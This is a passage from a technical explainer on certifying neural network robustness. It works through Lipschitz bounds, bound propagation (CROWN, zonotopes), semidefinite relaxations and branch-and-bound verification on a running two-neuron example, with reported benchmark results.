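A proof about one region only needs a K that is valid in that region. In the running example, both ReLUs are inactive throughout a small box around (−0.5, 0), so the gap is constant and K is zero. In a small box around (0.5, 0), both are active and K is 2. Shi and colleagues first bound the input to every neuron to find which ReLUs are certain to stay active or inactive, and then bound the slopes that remain possible.

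| Network | Product of layer norms | Local constant |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, four layers | 80,240 | 5,459 |
| Small colour photographs, six layers | 365 million | 1.05 million |

The values are averages over boxes around 100 test images, in the L-infinity norm. A constant of 1.05 million is still too large to be useful. Two logits could each change at that rate in opposite directions, so a lead of 10 would guarantee a radius of only about 0.000005. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this is roughly 1/800 of one grey level.

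A local Lipschitz constant K is valid only within its region, so the radius it certifies cannot extend beyond that region. Enlarging the region loosens this limit but usually raises K.

#### Semidefinite programs

*Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) introduced LipSDP, which considers all the layers together. If the input of a ReLU changes by a, its output changes by some amount b that has the same sign as a, or is zero, and is no larger. In either case b(a − b) is at least zero. LipSDP gives each neuron a weight λ that is not negative, and looks for the smallest K for which some choice of weights satisfies

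K² ‖Δx‖² − ‖Δz‖² ≥ λ1 b1(a1 − b1) + λ2 b2(a2 − b2) + ...

for all possible changes. Here ‖Δx‖ and ‖Δz‖ are the L2 sizes of the changes to the input and output. The right-hand side is never negative, so the output changes by at most K times as much as the input. Finding the best weights is a semidefinite program, a type of optimisation problem that has reliable solvers.

The program grows quickly with the depth of the network. Xu and Sivaranjani split it into one small problem per layer and added local information about the neurons, so the running time grows only linearly with depth. They tested the method on a digit classifier with three hidden layers of 128 neurons, trained so that its output changes slowly with its input. The average certified radius was 6.14 times the radius obtained from the product of the norms. On the random 30-layer network, their bound came close to the actual rate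 of change once the region was small enough.

### Networks built with a small K

Ordinary training does not keep K small. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) compares two image classifiers that were each about 45 per cent accurate. One had a Lipschitz bound of 15.2 and the other 7,618.8, in a norm that averages over the inputs. An attacker needed larger changes to fool the network with the smaller bound. Developers can choose a small K before training and design every layer to keep the network within that limit.

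#### The certified radius

The certified radius then follows from the network's output for a single input. Suppose that the whole vector of logits changes by at most K times the L2 size of the change to the input. The gap is the difference between two logits. If the vector of logits moves by an L2 distance of D, their difference can change by at most √2 D, which happens when one logit rises by D/√2 and the other falls by the same amount. If the intended class leads its closest rival by a margin M, its lead therefore stays positive for every change smaller than

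r = M / (√2 K)

For example, a margin of 1 and K = 1 give a radius of 0.71. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) gives the general formula for other norms. For L-infinity, 2 replaces √2, because both logits can move by the full amount. If K is a Lipschitz constant for the gap itself, as in the running example, the radius is M/K.

Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) point out in *LiST* that multiplying all the logits by 2 doubles both M and K, so the radius stays the same. The radius is therefore a better basis for comparing networks than a lower bound on the softmax confidence, which rises when the logits are scaled up.

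The radius can still be much smaller than the true distance to a counterexample, even when K is exact. In the running example, the smallest valid K for the gap is 2 in the L2 norm as well. At (0.5, 0) the gap is −1.5, so the certified radius is 0.75, which equals the distance to the nearest tie at (1.25, 0). At (−1, 0) the gap is −2.5 and the certified radius is 1.25, but the nearest tie is 2.25 away. The certified radius is too small there because the gap is flat on that side of the square, but the radius is calculated as if the gap rose at its maximum rate all the way.

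#### Designing the layers

Most designs give every layer a Lipschitz constant of 1, so the product for the whole network is also 1. Many use orthogonal weight matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. Because these matrices scale every direction equally, the product of the layer constants is closer to the network's true constant than it is in an ordinary network. In the running example, the first layer is an orthogonal matrix multiplied by √2, and multiplying the L2 norms gives the exact constant.

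Brau and colleagues describe three ways to impose the limit. The first adds a penalty to the training objective when a matrix is not orthogonal, but this usually makes the matrix only approximately orthogonal. The second computes each matrix from unrestricted numbers with a formula that always gives an orthogonal matrix. The third starts with orthogonal matrices and makes every training step move along the set of orthogonal matrices.

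Some methods divide a layer's weights by an estimate of their largest singular value. Power iteration, the usual estimation method, approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes K too small and the certified radius too large. This is the same kind of mistake as DeepGO's estimate from sampled slopes. Other algorithms, such as Gram iteration, avoid this mistake by approaching the value from above. Rounding errors can also make a certificate invalid.

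Training has to reward large margins as well as a small K, because a network with tiny margins has tiny certified radii even when K is small. One common method subtracts a fixed amount from the correct class's logit during training, so that logit must exceed the others by more than that amount for the loss to be low. Keeping K small reduces accuracy, since a network whose output changes slowly has difficulty separating similar images that belong to different classes. Chiron and colleagues found that a network limited to K = 1 was much less accurate than one trained with K = 32.

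#### The best results in 2025 and 2026

The strongest results come from LipNeXt (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026), which uses orthogonal matrices and replaces convolutions, the usual way of combining neighbouring pixels, with shifts of the image data. The table compares it with BRONet, a leading design from 2025. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which provably no change within the given L2 radius alters the answer.

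| Dataset | Network | Accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 87.2% | 78.3% | 54.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 92.7% | 81.7% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | BRONet | 61.6% | 49.1% | 27.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 63.6% | 55.2% | 28.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | BRONet | 41.2% | 29.0% | 12.1% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | LipNeXt | 45.5% | 35.0% | 18.0% |
| ImageNet | BRONet | 52.3% | 40.7% | – |
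| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 57.0% | 41.2% | – |

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes. On the two CIFAR datasets, BRONet and LipNeXt also trained on images from a generative model. Without those images, enlarging LipNeXt beyond a certain size raised its accuracy but lowered its certified accuracy. On ImageNet, only BRONet used generated images.

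These radii are small. On a CIFAR image with 3,072 values, an L2 change of 36/255 spread evenly alters each value by about 0.65 of a grey level, and a change of 108/255 alters each by about two levels. Hu and colleagues also trained a version of LipNeXt for a radius of 1 on ImageNet. Its accuracy was 41.0 per cent, compared with 18.8 per cent for an earlier network, and its certified accuracy was 22.4 per cent, compared with 14.2 per cent. Nearly half of LipNeXt's correct answers had no certificate at that radius, although some of them may still be safe.

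LipNeXt has up to two billion parameters, whereas most earlier networks of this kind had fewer than 100 million. On a 400-class subset of ImageNet, making the layers four times as wide raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9 to 30.0 per cent. Increasing the depth from 64 to 128 layers did not help.

Larger radii also involve a trade-off between certified accuracy and ordinary accuracy. Among networks trained without generated images, the 2022 network AOL still had the highest certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 108/255, with 49.0 per cent against 45.9 per cent for the better of two LipNeXt models. But AOL classified only 71.6 per cent of the unaltered images correctly, compared with 81.5 per cent for that LipNeXt model.

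The method does not yet work well for transformers, the networks behind language models. Ruan and colleagues wrote in 2018 that all known layers used for classification were Lipschitz continuous. Attention, the central operation of a transformer, is an exception because it multiplies parts of the input by each other. The output can change faster as the input values grow, so no single K is valid for all inputs. A finite K exists on any bounded region, and researchers have designed versions of attention for which one K holds everywhere. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

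Randomised smoothing avoids this restriction because the added noise limits the rate of change. If p is the probability that a noisy copy receives the winning class, then Φ⁻¹(p) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of L2 distance, for any network. The winning class keeps its majority until Φ⁻¹(p) falls to zero, which gives the radius σ × Φ⁻¹(p) from the previous section. The constant 1/σ is known exactly, but estimating p takes thousands of runs, whereas a network with a built-in K can certify its answer from one run.

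## Bounding the gap by passing the whole region through the network

Bound propagation uses more of the network's structure than a Lipschitz constant, which reduces a whole region to one number. Starting from the input region, it computes, layer by layer, a set that contains every value that layer's neurons can take. The set for the last layer gives an upper bound on the gap. α,β-CROWN, the winner of VNN-COMP 2026, combines this method with splitting the problem into cases, as Ladner and colleagues describe.

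### Interval bound propagation

The simplest choice of set is a box, which gives each neuron an interval. Write a for the weighted sum that a neuron feeds into its ReLU. If each value v_j from the previous layer lies between l_j and u_j, a positive weight contributes most at u_j and a negative weight contributes most at l_j. The upper bound on a = w_1 v_1 + ... + w_n v_n + b is therefore

b + (sum of w_j u_j over positive weights) + (sum of w_j l_j over negative weights)

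The formula for the lower bound is the same, with l_j and u_j swapped. ReLU never falls as its input rises, so it turns the interval from l to u into the interval from max(0, l) to max(0, u). Repeating these two steps through the network takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

In the running example, a1 = x1 + x2 and a2 = x1 − x2. Both lie between −2 and 2 over the square, so h1 and h2 lie between 0 and 2. Bounding the two logits separately from these intervals gives 3.5, the crude bound from the first section.

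A verifier can improve this bound without extra computation by subtracting the weights of the two classes before it applies the last layer. That layer then computes g = h1 + h2 − 2.5 directly, and the gap is at most 2 + 2 − 2.5 = 1.5.

The order of these steps can determine whether the proof succeeds. Singh and colleagues work through a small network whose first layer also computes x1 + x2 and x1 − x2. With their intervals, the intended class's logit is at least 0.6 and the rival's is at most 1.6, which is not enough to prove the property. Subtracting the logits before bounding them, with the same intervals for the hidden neurons, gives a gap of at most −0.2, which proves it.

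In the running example, the bound of 1.5 is still too high because the intervals bound each neuron separately, even though both neurons depend on the same inputs. h1 reaches 2 only at (1, 1) and h2 only at (1, −1), so no input makes both equal 2, but the box contains the point where they do. The pairs (a1, a2) that real inputs produce form a diamond, |a1| + |a2| ≤ 2, which fills only half of the box.

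The error can grow with every layer. For example, a layer might rotate its two inputs by 45 degrees and add constants large enough to keep both ReLUs active. Eight such layers rotate a square through a full circle, leaving its size and shape unchanged. But interval propagation replaces the rotated square with an upright box at each layer, and each box is √2 times as wide as the last. After eight layers, the intervals are 16 times too wide.

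Intervals are still useful as a first test because they settle easy queries quickly. They can also be tight on networks trained with these bounds.

### Replacing a ReLU with straight lines

To keep track of how each neuron depends on the inputs, a verifier can store a formula for it instead of two numbers. Weighted sums of these formulas can be computed exactly. A ReLU whose input is never negative leaves the formula unchanged, and one whose input is never positive gives zero. Only an unstable neuron, with l < 0 < u, needs an approximation.

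The usual approximation is a triangle with three sides:

h ≥ 0
h ≥ a
h ≤ u(a − l)/(u − l)

The third side is the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u). The triangle is the smallest convex set that contains the ReLU's graph between l and u. In the running example, l = −2 and u = 2 for both neurons, so the upper line is (a + 2)/2. Its largest error is at a = 0, where the ReLU is 0 and the line is 1.

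#### Substituting back to the inputs

The verifier now starts with the gap and works backwards. To find an upper bound, it replaces a neuron that has a positive coefficient with its upper line, and a neuron that has a negative coefficient with a lower line. Both coefficients in h1 + h2 − 2.5 are positive, so

g ≤ (a1 + 2)/2 + (a2 + 2)/2 − 2.5 = (a1 + a2)/2 − 0.5

Stopping here and using the intervals for a1 and a2 would give 1.5 again. Substituting a1 = x1 + x2 and a2 = x1 − x2 makes x2 cancel:

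g ≤ x1 − 0.5

Since x1 is at most 1, the gap is at most 0.5. This bound is much better than 1.5, but it still does not prove the property, even though the property is true. At (1, 0), both a1 and a2 equal 1, so each ReLU gives 1 while its upper line gives 1.5. The two errors of 0.5 add up to 1, which is the whole distance between the bound of 0.5 and the true maximum of −0.5.

In a deeper network, the verifier repeats the substitution through every layer. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018) introduced this method as CROWN and applied it to ReLU and to smooth functions such as tanh and the sigmoid. DeepPoly, developed separately, uses the same kind of bounds, and Singh and colleagues treat the two as one method.

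The triangles depend on l and u, so the verifier first has to bound the input to every hidden neuron, usually by treating that neuron as if it were the output. Loose values of l and u make the bound on the gap looser. If the verifier used l = −4 and u = 4 for both neurons in the example, each upper line would be (a + 4)/2 and the bound on the gap would be 2.5 instead of 0.5.

Bounding one neuron this way takes time proportional to the number of layers times the square of their width. For a neuron near the output of a network with ten layers of 1,000 neurons, that is about 10 million multiplications, and the network has 10,000 neurons to bound. Graphics processors handle this work well because it consists of matrix multiplications.

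#### Zonotopes and star sets

A zonotope stores each neuron's value as a sum of shared terms that each vary between −1 and 1. For an unstable ReLU it uses two parallel lines and adds a new term for the position between them. In the running example,

h1 = 0.5 + 0.5(x1 + x2) + 0.5 e1
h2 = 0.5 + 0.5(x1 − x2) + 0.5 e2

where e1 and e2 are the new terms. When the verifier adds h1 and h2, x2 cancels as before, and the bound on the gap is again 0.5. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks*, used the same pair of parallel lines in a tool called Neurify. Their previous tool had fallen back to plain intervals at every unstable neuron, and the lines removed on average about 60 per cent more of the overestimation.

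Star sets add linear constraints between the terms, so they can represent the full triangle. However, bounding a neuron can require solving two linear programs, which are optimisation problems with a linear objective and linear constraints. Singh and colleagues describe star sets as more expressive than zonotopes and DeepPoly, but as needing the most computation of the three.

### Choosing the lower slope

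The upper line of the triangle is fixed once l and u are known, but the lower line is not. For any slope α between 0 and 1,

h ≥ α a

This holds for positive a because α a is at most a, and for negative a because α a is at most zero. Early methods set the slope with a heuristic, such as minimizing the area between the two lines.

A lower bound on z_A = h1 − h2 + 2.5 shows how much the choice can matter. Here h1 takes its lower line and h2 its upper line, so

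z_A ≥ α(x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2 + 2)/2 + 2.5 = (α − 0.5) x1 + (α + 0.5) x2 + 1.5

With α = 1, the smallest value of this expression over the square is −0.5. With any α from 0 to 0.5 it is 0.5, which is the true minimum.

α-CROWN, which Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Fast and Complete*, finds good slopes by gradient ascent. It computes how the lower bound on the margin changes with each α, moves all the slopes a small step in the direction that raises it, and repeats. Raising a lower bound on the margin is the same as reducing an upper bound on the gap. Starting from α = 1 in the example, the bound on z_A rises by 2 for each unit by which α falls, until α reaches 0.5. The formula printed in the paper takes the minimum over α for the lower bound, which would select the worst slope; it should take the maximum.

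α-CROWN can't improve the bound of 0.5 on the gap in the running example. Both neurons have positive coefficients there, so only the upper lines enter, and they contain no α. The slopes can also help indirectly in a deep network, by tightening l and u for later layers, but in the example l and u are already exact.

If l and u stay fixed, the best slopes give the same bound as a linear program over all the triangles. Xu and colleagues also optimise the slopes used to compute l and u, so α-CROWN can give a tighter bound than a linear program with fixed l and u. α-CROWN also runs on graphics processors, which ordinary linear programming solvers don't use well.

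### Why the optimisation can stop early

A verifier can stop improving the slopes at any time and still have a valid bound. This is because duality replaces the search for the worst point of a relaxation with a search for the tightest bound, in which every candidate gives a valid bound.

The running example needs only the two upper lines. At every point that satisfies them, (a1 + 2)/2 − h1 and (a2 + 2)/2 − h2 are at least zero. Adding λ times each of these to the gap, for any λ ≥ 0, can therefore only raise it:

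g ≤ h1 + h2 − 2.5 + λ((a1 + 2)/2 − h1) + λ((a2 + 2)/2 − h2)

Since a1 + a2 = 2 x1, the right-hand side simplifies to

(1 − λ)(h1 + h2) + λ x1 + 2λ − 2.5

If h1, h2 and x1 vary independently within their intervals, then for λ between 0 and 1 the largest value is 4(1 − λ) + 3λ − 2.5 = 1.5 − λ.

Setting the multiplier λ to 0 gives an upper bound of 1.5, the same as interval propagation, and setting it to 1 gives 0.5, the same as CROWN. λ = 0.5 and λ = 2 give 1.0 and 3.5, which are also valid bounds but looser than CROWN's.

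A direct search for the relaxation's maximum doesn't have this advantage. If the search stops early, the value it has reached may be below the maximum, so it isn't guaranteed to be an upper bound, just as a sampled gap isn't. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) likewise say in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* that an earlier dual method gives a valid upper bound at every step of the optimisation.

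### The limit of single-neuron relaxations

The lowest dual bound that any choice of multipliers can give equals the maximum over the triangles. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) proved this in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* for a large family of methods that relax each activation function separately. They also proved that taking the dual of the original problem, with exact ReLUs instead of triangles, leads to the same limit. For ReLU networks, no method in this family, including CROWN, DeepPoly and Neurify's lines, can give a bound below that maximum.

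To measure the limit, Salman and colleagues solved a linear program for the smallest and largest input of every hidden neuron, and then for every gap. The experiments took more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines. The researchers compared the results with those of a fast method that sets the multipliers by a rule and an exact solver limited to an hour per query.

The table shows three versions of a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, and each figure is a share of test images. The attack column covers images for which PGD found a counterexample, including those the network misclassified even before any change. The exact solver's result is a range where it ran out of time. The last two columns cover images that the method could not prove safe.

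| Training | L-infinity radius | Attack succeeds | Truly unsafe, by exact solver | Unproved at the limit | Unproved by the fast method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 10.06% | 10.16–13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| On PGD's counterexamples | 0.1 | 15.86% | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| To make the fast bound tight | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

For the ordinary network, the exact solver left at most 13.48 per cent of images unsafe or undecided. The best single-neuron relaxation failed on 26.41 per cent, so at least 12.9 per cent of all test images were safe but no method in the family could prove it. The limit matters much less for the network trained with the fast bound. In a separate test on ten digit images, for networks with ordinary or PGD training, the radii that the relaxations could prove were 1.5 to 5 times smaller than those at which PGD succeeded.

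Better slopes can therefore recover only part of the loss. To recover the rest, a verifier has to either use information that separate triangles leave out or split the problem into cases.

### Using more information about each neuron

The triangle relaxation bounds a neuron's output using only the weighted sum a of its inputs. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) tightens the relaxation of a single neuron by using those inputs individually.

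This is enough to solve the running example. Since x1 is at most 1, x1 + x2 is at most 1 + x2. Zero is also at most 1 + x2, because x2 is at least −1. So

h1 = max(0, x1 + x2) ≤ 1 + x2

Similarly, h2 ≤ 1 − x2. Adding this to h1 ≤ 1 + x2 gives h1 + h2 ≤ 2, so the gap is at most −0.5, which is the exact maximum. The triangle relaxation gives a looser bound because its upper line for h1, (x1 + x2 + 2)/2, is the average of 1 + x1 and 1 + x2, while h1 can't exceed either of them.

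The number of such inequalities can grow exponentially with the number of inputs to a neuron, so the method adds only those that the current solution violates. In the paper's experiments, a fast version proved more properties than the best possible method based on triangles.

#### Constraints on several neurons at once

Multi-neuron relaxations look for constraints that link a group of neurons in the same layer. As *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) explains, they compute the smallest convex set that contains the group's joint inputs and outputs.

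In the running example, the group is h1 and h2, and the joint inputs form the diamond |a1| + |a2| ≤ 2. A ReLU's output never exceeds the absolute value of its input, so

h1 + h2 ≤ |a1| + |a2| ≤ 2

This single constraint also lowers the bound to exactly −0.5. The verifier needs the diamond to find it, because the separate intervals for a1 and a2 allow the point where both are 2, which violates the constraint.

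*A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification* (2021) reports that k-ReLU, which relaxes several neurons together, proved 506 regions safe for a test network, while RefineZono, which relaxes neurons one at a time, proved 316.

The amount of computation depends mainly on the choice of groups. A layer with 1,000 unstable neurons has about 500,000 pairs and 166 million groups of three, and the convex set for a group is more complicated for larger groups. Practical tools therefore use a limited number of small groups, often of neurons that share many inputs.

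*Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) proves that multi-neuron relaxations are also incomplete for general ReLU networks, even with larger groups of neurons. Adding suitable ReLU neurons to the network, or dividing the input region into convex parts, can make them complete. Single-neuron relaxations get no comparable benefit from added neurons, and they need the region divided into more parts.

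### Semidefinite relaxations

Another way to link neurons is to reason about their products. Raghunathan and colleagues write the ReLU h = max(0, a) as three conditions:

h ≥ 0
h ≥ a
h(h − a) = 0

The last condition forces h to equal either 0 or a, and the other two select the larger. The relaxation replaces each product, such as h1² or x1 h1, with a new variable, which makes all the conditions linear. The new variables need not equal the products they replace, but they must form a positive semidefinite matrix, which means that the square of any weighted sum of the original variables, when computed from the new variables, is never negative. The result is a semidefinite program, the type of problem used earlier to bound Lipschitz constants.

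A short calculation shows how this works on the running example. Let s = h1 + h2 and d = h1 − h2. The ReLU conditions give h1² = h1 a1 and h2² = h2 a2. Adding these and doubling gives

s² + d² = 2 x1 s + 2 x2 d

Because squares are never negative, 2 x1 s ≤ 2 x1² + s²/2 and 2 x2 d ≤ x2² + d². Both x1² and x2² are at most 1, so

s² + d² ≤ 3 + s²/2 + d²

Therefore s² is at most 6, s is at most 2.45, and the gap is at most −0.05, which proves the property. Weighting the squares differently lowers the bound on s to 1 + √2 and the bound on the gap to −0.086. This is the tightest bound the basic semidefinite program can give here, although the true maximum gap is −0.5.

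Raghunathan and colleagues compared the semidefinite program with the triangles on the same two neurons and also found that the semidefinite program gave the tighter bound. The triangle is tighter for a single ReLU, but the semidefinite program has the advantage when several neurons share inputs. For networks with random weights, that advantage grows with the square root of the dimension.

*Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes the version for deeper networks, which adds every neuron's lower and upper bounds, written as quadratic constraints. The matrix has a row for each neuron, so doubling the number of neurons quadruples the number of entries and makes each step take about eight times as long in standard solvers.

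#### Doubly non-negative programs

The semidefinite program does not enforce the rule that the product of two non-negative quantities is non-negative. For example, h1 and h2 − a2 are both at least zero, so h1(h2 − a2) must be too. A doubly non-negative program adds all the conditions of this kind. *(DNN)^2* (Zhang, Papalia and colleagues, 2026) plots the possible values of the running example's two neurons under both relaxations, and the doubly non-negative program's set is strictly smaller.

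The method was tested on small networks with random weights, two inputs and at most a few layers, using 100 networks for each design. The doubly non-negative bound matched the exact answer in all but two cases. The ordinary semidefinite bound became looser as the networks grew.

Solving the full program is slow, and the solver ran out of memory on a toy network with layers 11 neurons wide. Zhang and colleagues therefore replaced the large matrix with the product of a two-column matrix and its transpose. The solution time then grew roughly linearly with network size. On a network with ten hidden neurons, this version matched the exact answer in 95 per cent of queries.

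The faster version is no longer convex, so a solver can stop at a local optimum. When the verifier is maximising the gap, the value there may be below the relaxation's true maximum, so it can't be trusted as an upper bound. Zhang and colleagues designed a check that confirms when the solver has found the global optimum, and in their tests it never accepted a solution that wasn't globally optimal. But they ran the check as a semidefinite program as large as the original, so the complete method doesn't yet scale. It is also unknown whether the relaxation stays nearly exact for larger, trained networks.

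A related, stronger relaxation provably has no error in some cases. *Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification* (2026) studies when this happens in networks with one hidden layer where each unstable neuron shares inputs with at most one other, as in the running example. Neurons in image classifiers usually share inputs with many others.

#### Semidefinite bounds for L2 regions

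For L2 balls, researchers can get much of the benefit without solving a large optimization problem. Ordinary bound propagation gives loose bounds on these regions because it puts a box around the values entering each layer. In 3,072 dimensions, the corners of the smallest box around a ball are 55 times as far from the centre as the ball's surface.

SDP-CROWN (2025) also encloses these values in an ellipsoid whose axes line up with the neurons, and uses a semidefinite relaxation to derive a linear bound for each layer. The rest of the calculation is the same as in CROWN. But a weight matrix usually tilts an ellipsoid, and an axis-aligned ellipsoid that encloses the tilted one can be much larger.

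Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) keep the tilted shape in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*. Doing so exactly would require a large semidefinite condition, so they use a stricter condition that is easier to check, based on the sizes of the entries in each row of a matrix. They also let the verifier choose the slope of each linear bound freely.

The table gives the share of test images proved safe. The second column gives the share on which the PGD attack found no counterexample. No sound method can prove a larger share safe.

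| Network and L2 radius | PGD fails | Product of layer norms | α-CROWN | SDP-CROWN | Chiu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, trained for a small Lipschitz constant, 0.3 | 84% | 77% | 0% | 79.5% | 82.5% |
| Digits, trained on counterexamples, 0.25 | 98.5% | 0% | 0% | 33% | 90.5% |
| Colour photographs, trained on counterexamples, 32/255 | 63.5% | 0% | 0.5% | 9% | 39.5% |

In the first row, even the product of layer norms from the previous section does well, because training kept it small. On the other two networks, which have large Lipschitz constants, the new method proves far more than the other methods. It took about 4 seconds per image on the second network and 25 on the third, compared with about 2.5 for α-CROWN. On the photographs, it still left 24 per cent of images undecided.

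### What each bound costs and when to use it

For the running example, the last column gives the radius of the box around (0, 0) below which each method proves the property. The property is true for every radius below 1.25.

| Method | Upper bound on the gap in the square | Proves radii below |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals, each logit separately | 3.5 | 0.417 |
| Intervals, logits subtracted first | 1.5 | 0.625 |
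| CROWN, α-CROWN, zonotopes or star sets | 0.5 | 0.833 |
| Semidefinite program | −0.086 | 1.035 |
| Tightened single neurons, or a joint constraint | −0.5 | 1.25 |

The order of the last two rows is specific to this example, where one inequality is enough to give the exact answer. In a deep network, a joint constraint on one pair of neurons may barely change the bound.

It makes sense to try the methods that need the least computation first. Intervals with subtraction need almost none, and CROWN is usually the next step for L-infinity boxes. Chiu and colleagues write that bound propagation scales to networks with millions of neurons, while full semidefinite programs need a prohibitive amount of computation above about 10,000. α-CROWN repeats the backward pass many times to optimise the slopes, which is worthwhile if the bound is affected by unstable neurons whose lower lines have adjustable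 slopes.

Multi-neuron constraints suit a query whose bound is slightly above zero, especially if many unstable neurons share inputs. Full semidefinite or doubly non-negative programs suit small networks, such as some controllers, where a tight bound justifies minutes of computation. For L2 balls, propagated ellipsoids are now a better first choice than boxes. If the bound is still positive, the verifier can split the problem into cases. A faster bound is then often more useful because the verifier has to compute it thousands of times.

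### Softmax and attention

Working with logits avoids the softmax at the end of a classifier, but transformers also use softmax inside their attention layers. These layers compute a score for each part of the input, turn the scores into weights with softmax, and use the weights to average a set of values.

Intervals don't capture the fact that the weights add up to one. For example, if two weights are each between 0.3 and 0.7 and both values equal 10, the weighted average is always 10, but interval propagation gives a range from 6 to 14.

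Linear bounds can keep more of the dependence. The exponential function curves upwards, so a straight line between its endpoints lies above it and a tangent lies below it. Products need their own bounds, because attention multiplies weights by values and also computes the scores from products. If p is at least l and q is at most u, then (p − l)(u − q) is at least zero, which gives

p q ≤ u p + l q − l u

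The right-hand side is linear in p and q when l and u are fixed numbers, so the verifier can keep substituting back to the inputs. Similar inequalities give lower bounds. The bounds on the scores, the exponentials, the division in softmax and the final products all add error, which passes into the next attention layer.

Singh and colleagues describe a version of zonotopes with dedicated rules for softmax and products of vectors. It can also represent L1 and L2 balls exactly, which suits changes to the numerical vectors that stand for words. α,β-CROWN also accepts transformers, using a library that applies linear bounds to general networks.

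## Splitting the problem until the answer is certain

CROWN's bound on the gap in the running example is 0.5, although the true maximum is −0.5. All of the error comes from the straight lines that replace the two ReLUs. A verifier can reduce or remove it by dividing the problem into cases where the lines fit better. Branch and bound does this systematically:

1. Start a list of open cases with one entry, the whole region.
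2. Take a case from the list and compute an upper bound on the gap.
3. If the bound is below zero, the property holds in that case, so close it.
4. If not, run the network on a promising input, such as the one where the linear bound is highest. If the gap there is zero or more, stop and answer "violated".
5. Otherwise split the case into two smaller ones that together cover it, and add both to the list.
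6. Return to step 2. If the list is empty, answer "holds". If time has run out, answer "unknown".

### Finishing the running example

One way to split the problem is to choose an unstable neuron and treat its inactive and active states as separate cases, since neither case needs an approximation for that neuron.

| Case | Linear bound on the gap | Highest value in the square | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
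| Whole square | x1 − 0.5 | 0.5 | split on the first neuron |
| First neuron inactive | (x1 − x2)/2 − 1.5 | −0.5 | proved |
| First neuron active | 1.5 x1 + 0.5 x2 − 1.5 | 0.5 | split on the second neuron |
| First active, second inactive | x1 + x2 − 2.5 | −0.5 | proved |
| Both active | 2 x1 − 2.5 | −0.5 | proved |

The proof takes three cases, one fewer than the hand calculation in the first section, because when the first neuron is inactive, the bound is already below zero and the second neuron's state doesn't matter. The method is practical for networks with hundreds of ReLUs because it closes cases early like this.

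Step 4 found no violation here, because the gap at (1, 0) is −0.5. If the constant in the gap were 1.9 instead of 2.5, the first linear bound would again be highest where x1 = 1. Running the network at (1, 0) would then give a gap of +0.1, and the search would end without any splits. Neurify, Wang and colleagues' tool, makes the same check. Its solver works on a relaxed problem, so an input it returns may not violate the property in the real network. Neurify therefore runs the real network on that input and splits another neuron if there is no violation.

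### Splitting inputs or neurons

A verifier can also split the input region, usually by halving the range of one input. Narrower input ranges give narrower ranges for the neurons, so the straight lines fit more closely. In the running example, halving the range of x1 lowers CROWN's bound to −1.17 for the left half of the square and +0.17 for the right half. Halving the right half again gives −0.7 and −0.1, so the verifier proves the property with three boxes. Halving x2 first would have been a poor choice, because the bound would be +0.17 in both halves.

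A faster but looser bound needs more cases. With plain intervals, the verifier has to cut the square into eight strips along x2 before every bound is below zero. That takes 15 bound computations, compared with five for CROWN. Each interval computation is so fast that the extra ones can still be worthwhile on a small problem. Agate, one of the tools that Ladner and colleagues describe, combines plain intervals with input splitting.

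Splitting inputs takes more splits as the largest gap approaches zero. If the constant were 2.01, the largest gap would be −0.01, and the verifier would have to halve x1 eight times, ending with nine boxes. Splitting the two neurons would still take three cases, because a ReLU whose state is fixed has no approximation error.

The choice between the two usually depends on the number of inputs. Input splitting suits networks with few inputs, such as ACAS Xu, which has five, or a controller with two to six. Splitting neurons works better for a digit image with 784 pixels, because halving every pixel's range would give far too many boxes and halving just one barely changes the bound. Wang and colleagues observe that only a small proportion of neurons are unstable in most networks, and a single neuron can combine information from many pixels. PyRAT splits inputs on small problems and ReLUs on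 larger networks, while another competition tool, CORA, splits both at once.

Neurify was on average 20 times faster than ReluVal, an earlier tool by Wang and colleagues that split inputs. Neurify also used tighter linear bounds, so the change in splitting can't explain all of the speedup.

Neuron splitting always terminates for a ReLU network. With k unstable neurons there are at most 2^k final cases, and in each case the network is a linear function whose exact maximum can be found with a linear program. Sigmoid neurons have no such linear cases, so although α,β-CROWN can tighten its bounds by dividing the range of a sigmoid's input, some approximation error remains in every piece.

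### Including the splits in bound propagation

Fixing a neuron as inactive also restricts the inputs to those that make it inactive. The verifier could ignore this restriction in the running example because the bounds were low enough over the whole square. In other cases, ignoring it can make the bound too loose, even after every neuron's state is fixed.

Suppose that two inputs each run from −1 to 1, and that one case fixes a neuron with input x1 + x2 as inactive. Suppose also that the rest of the network gives

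g ≤ x1 + 0.5 x2 − 0.8

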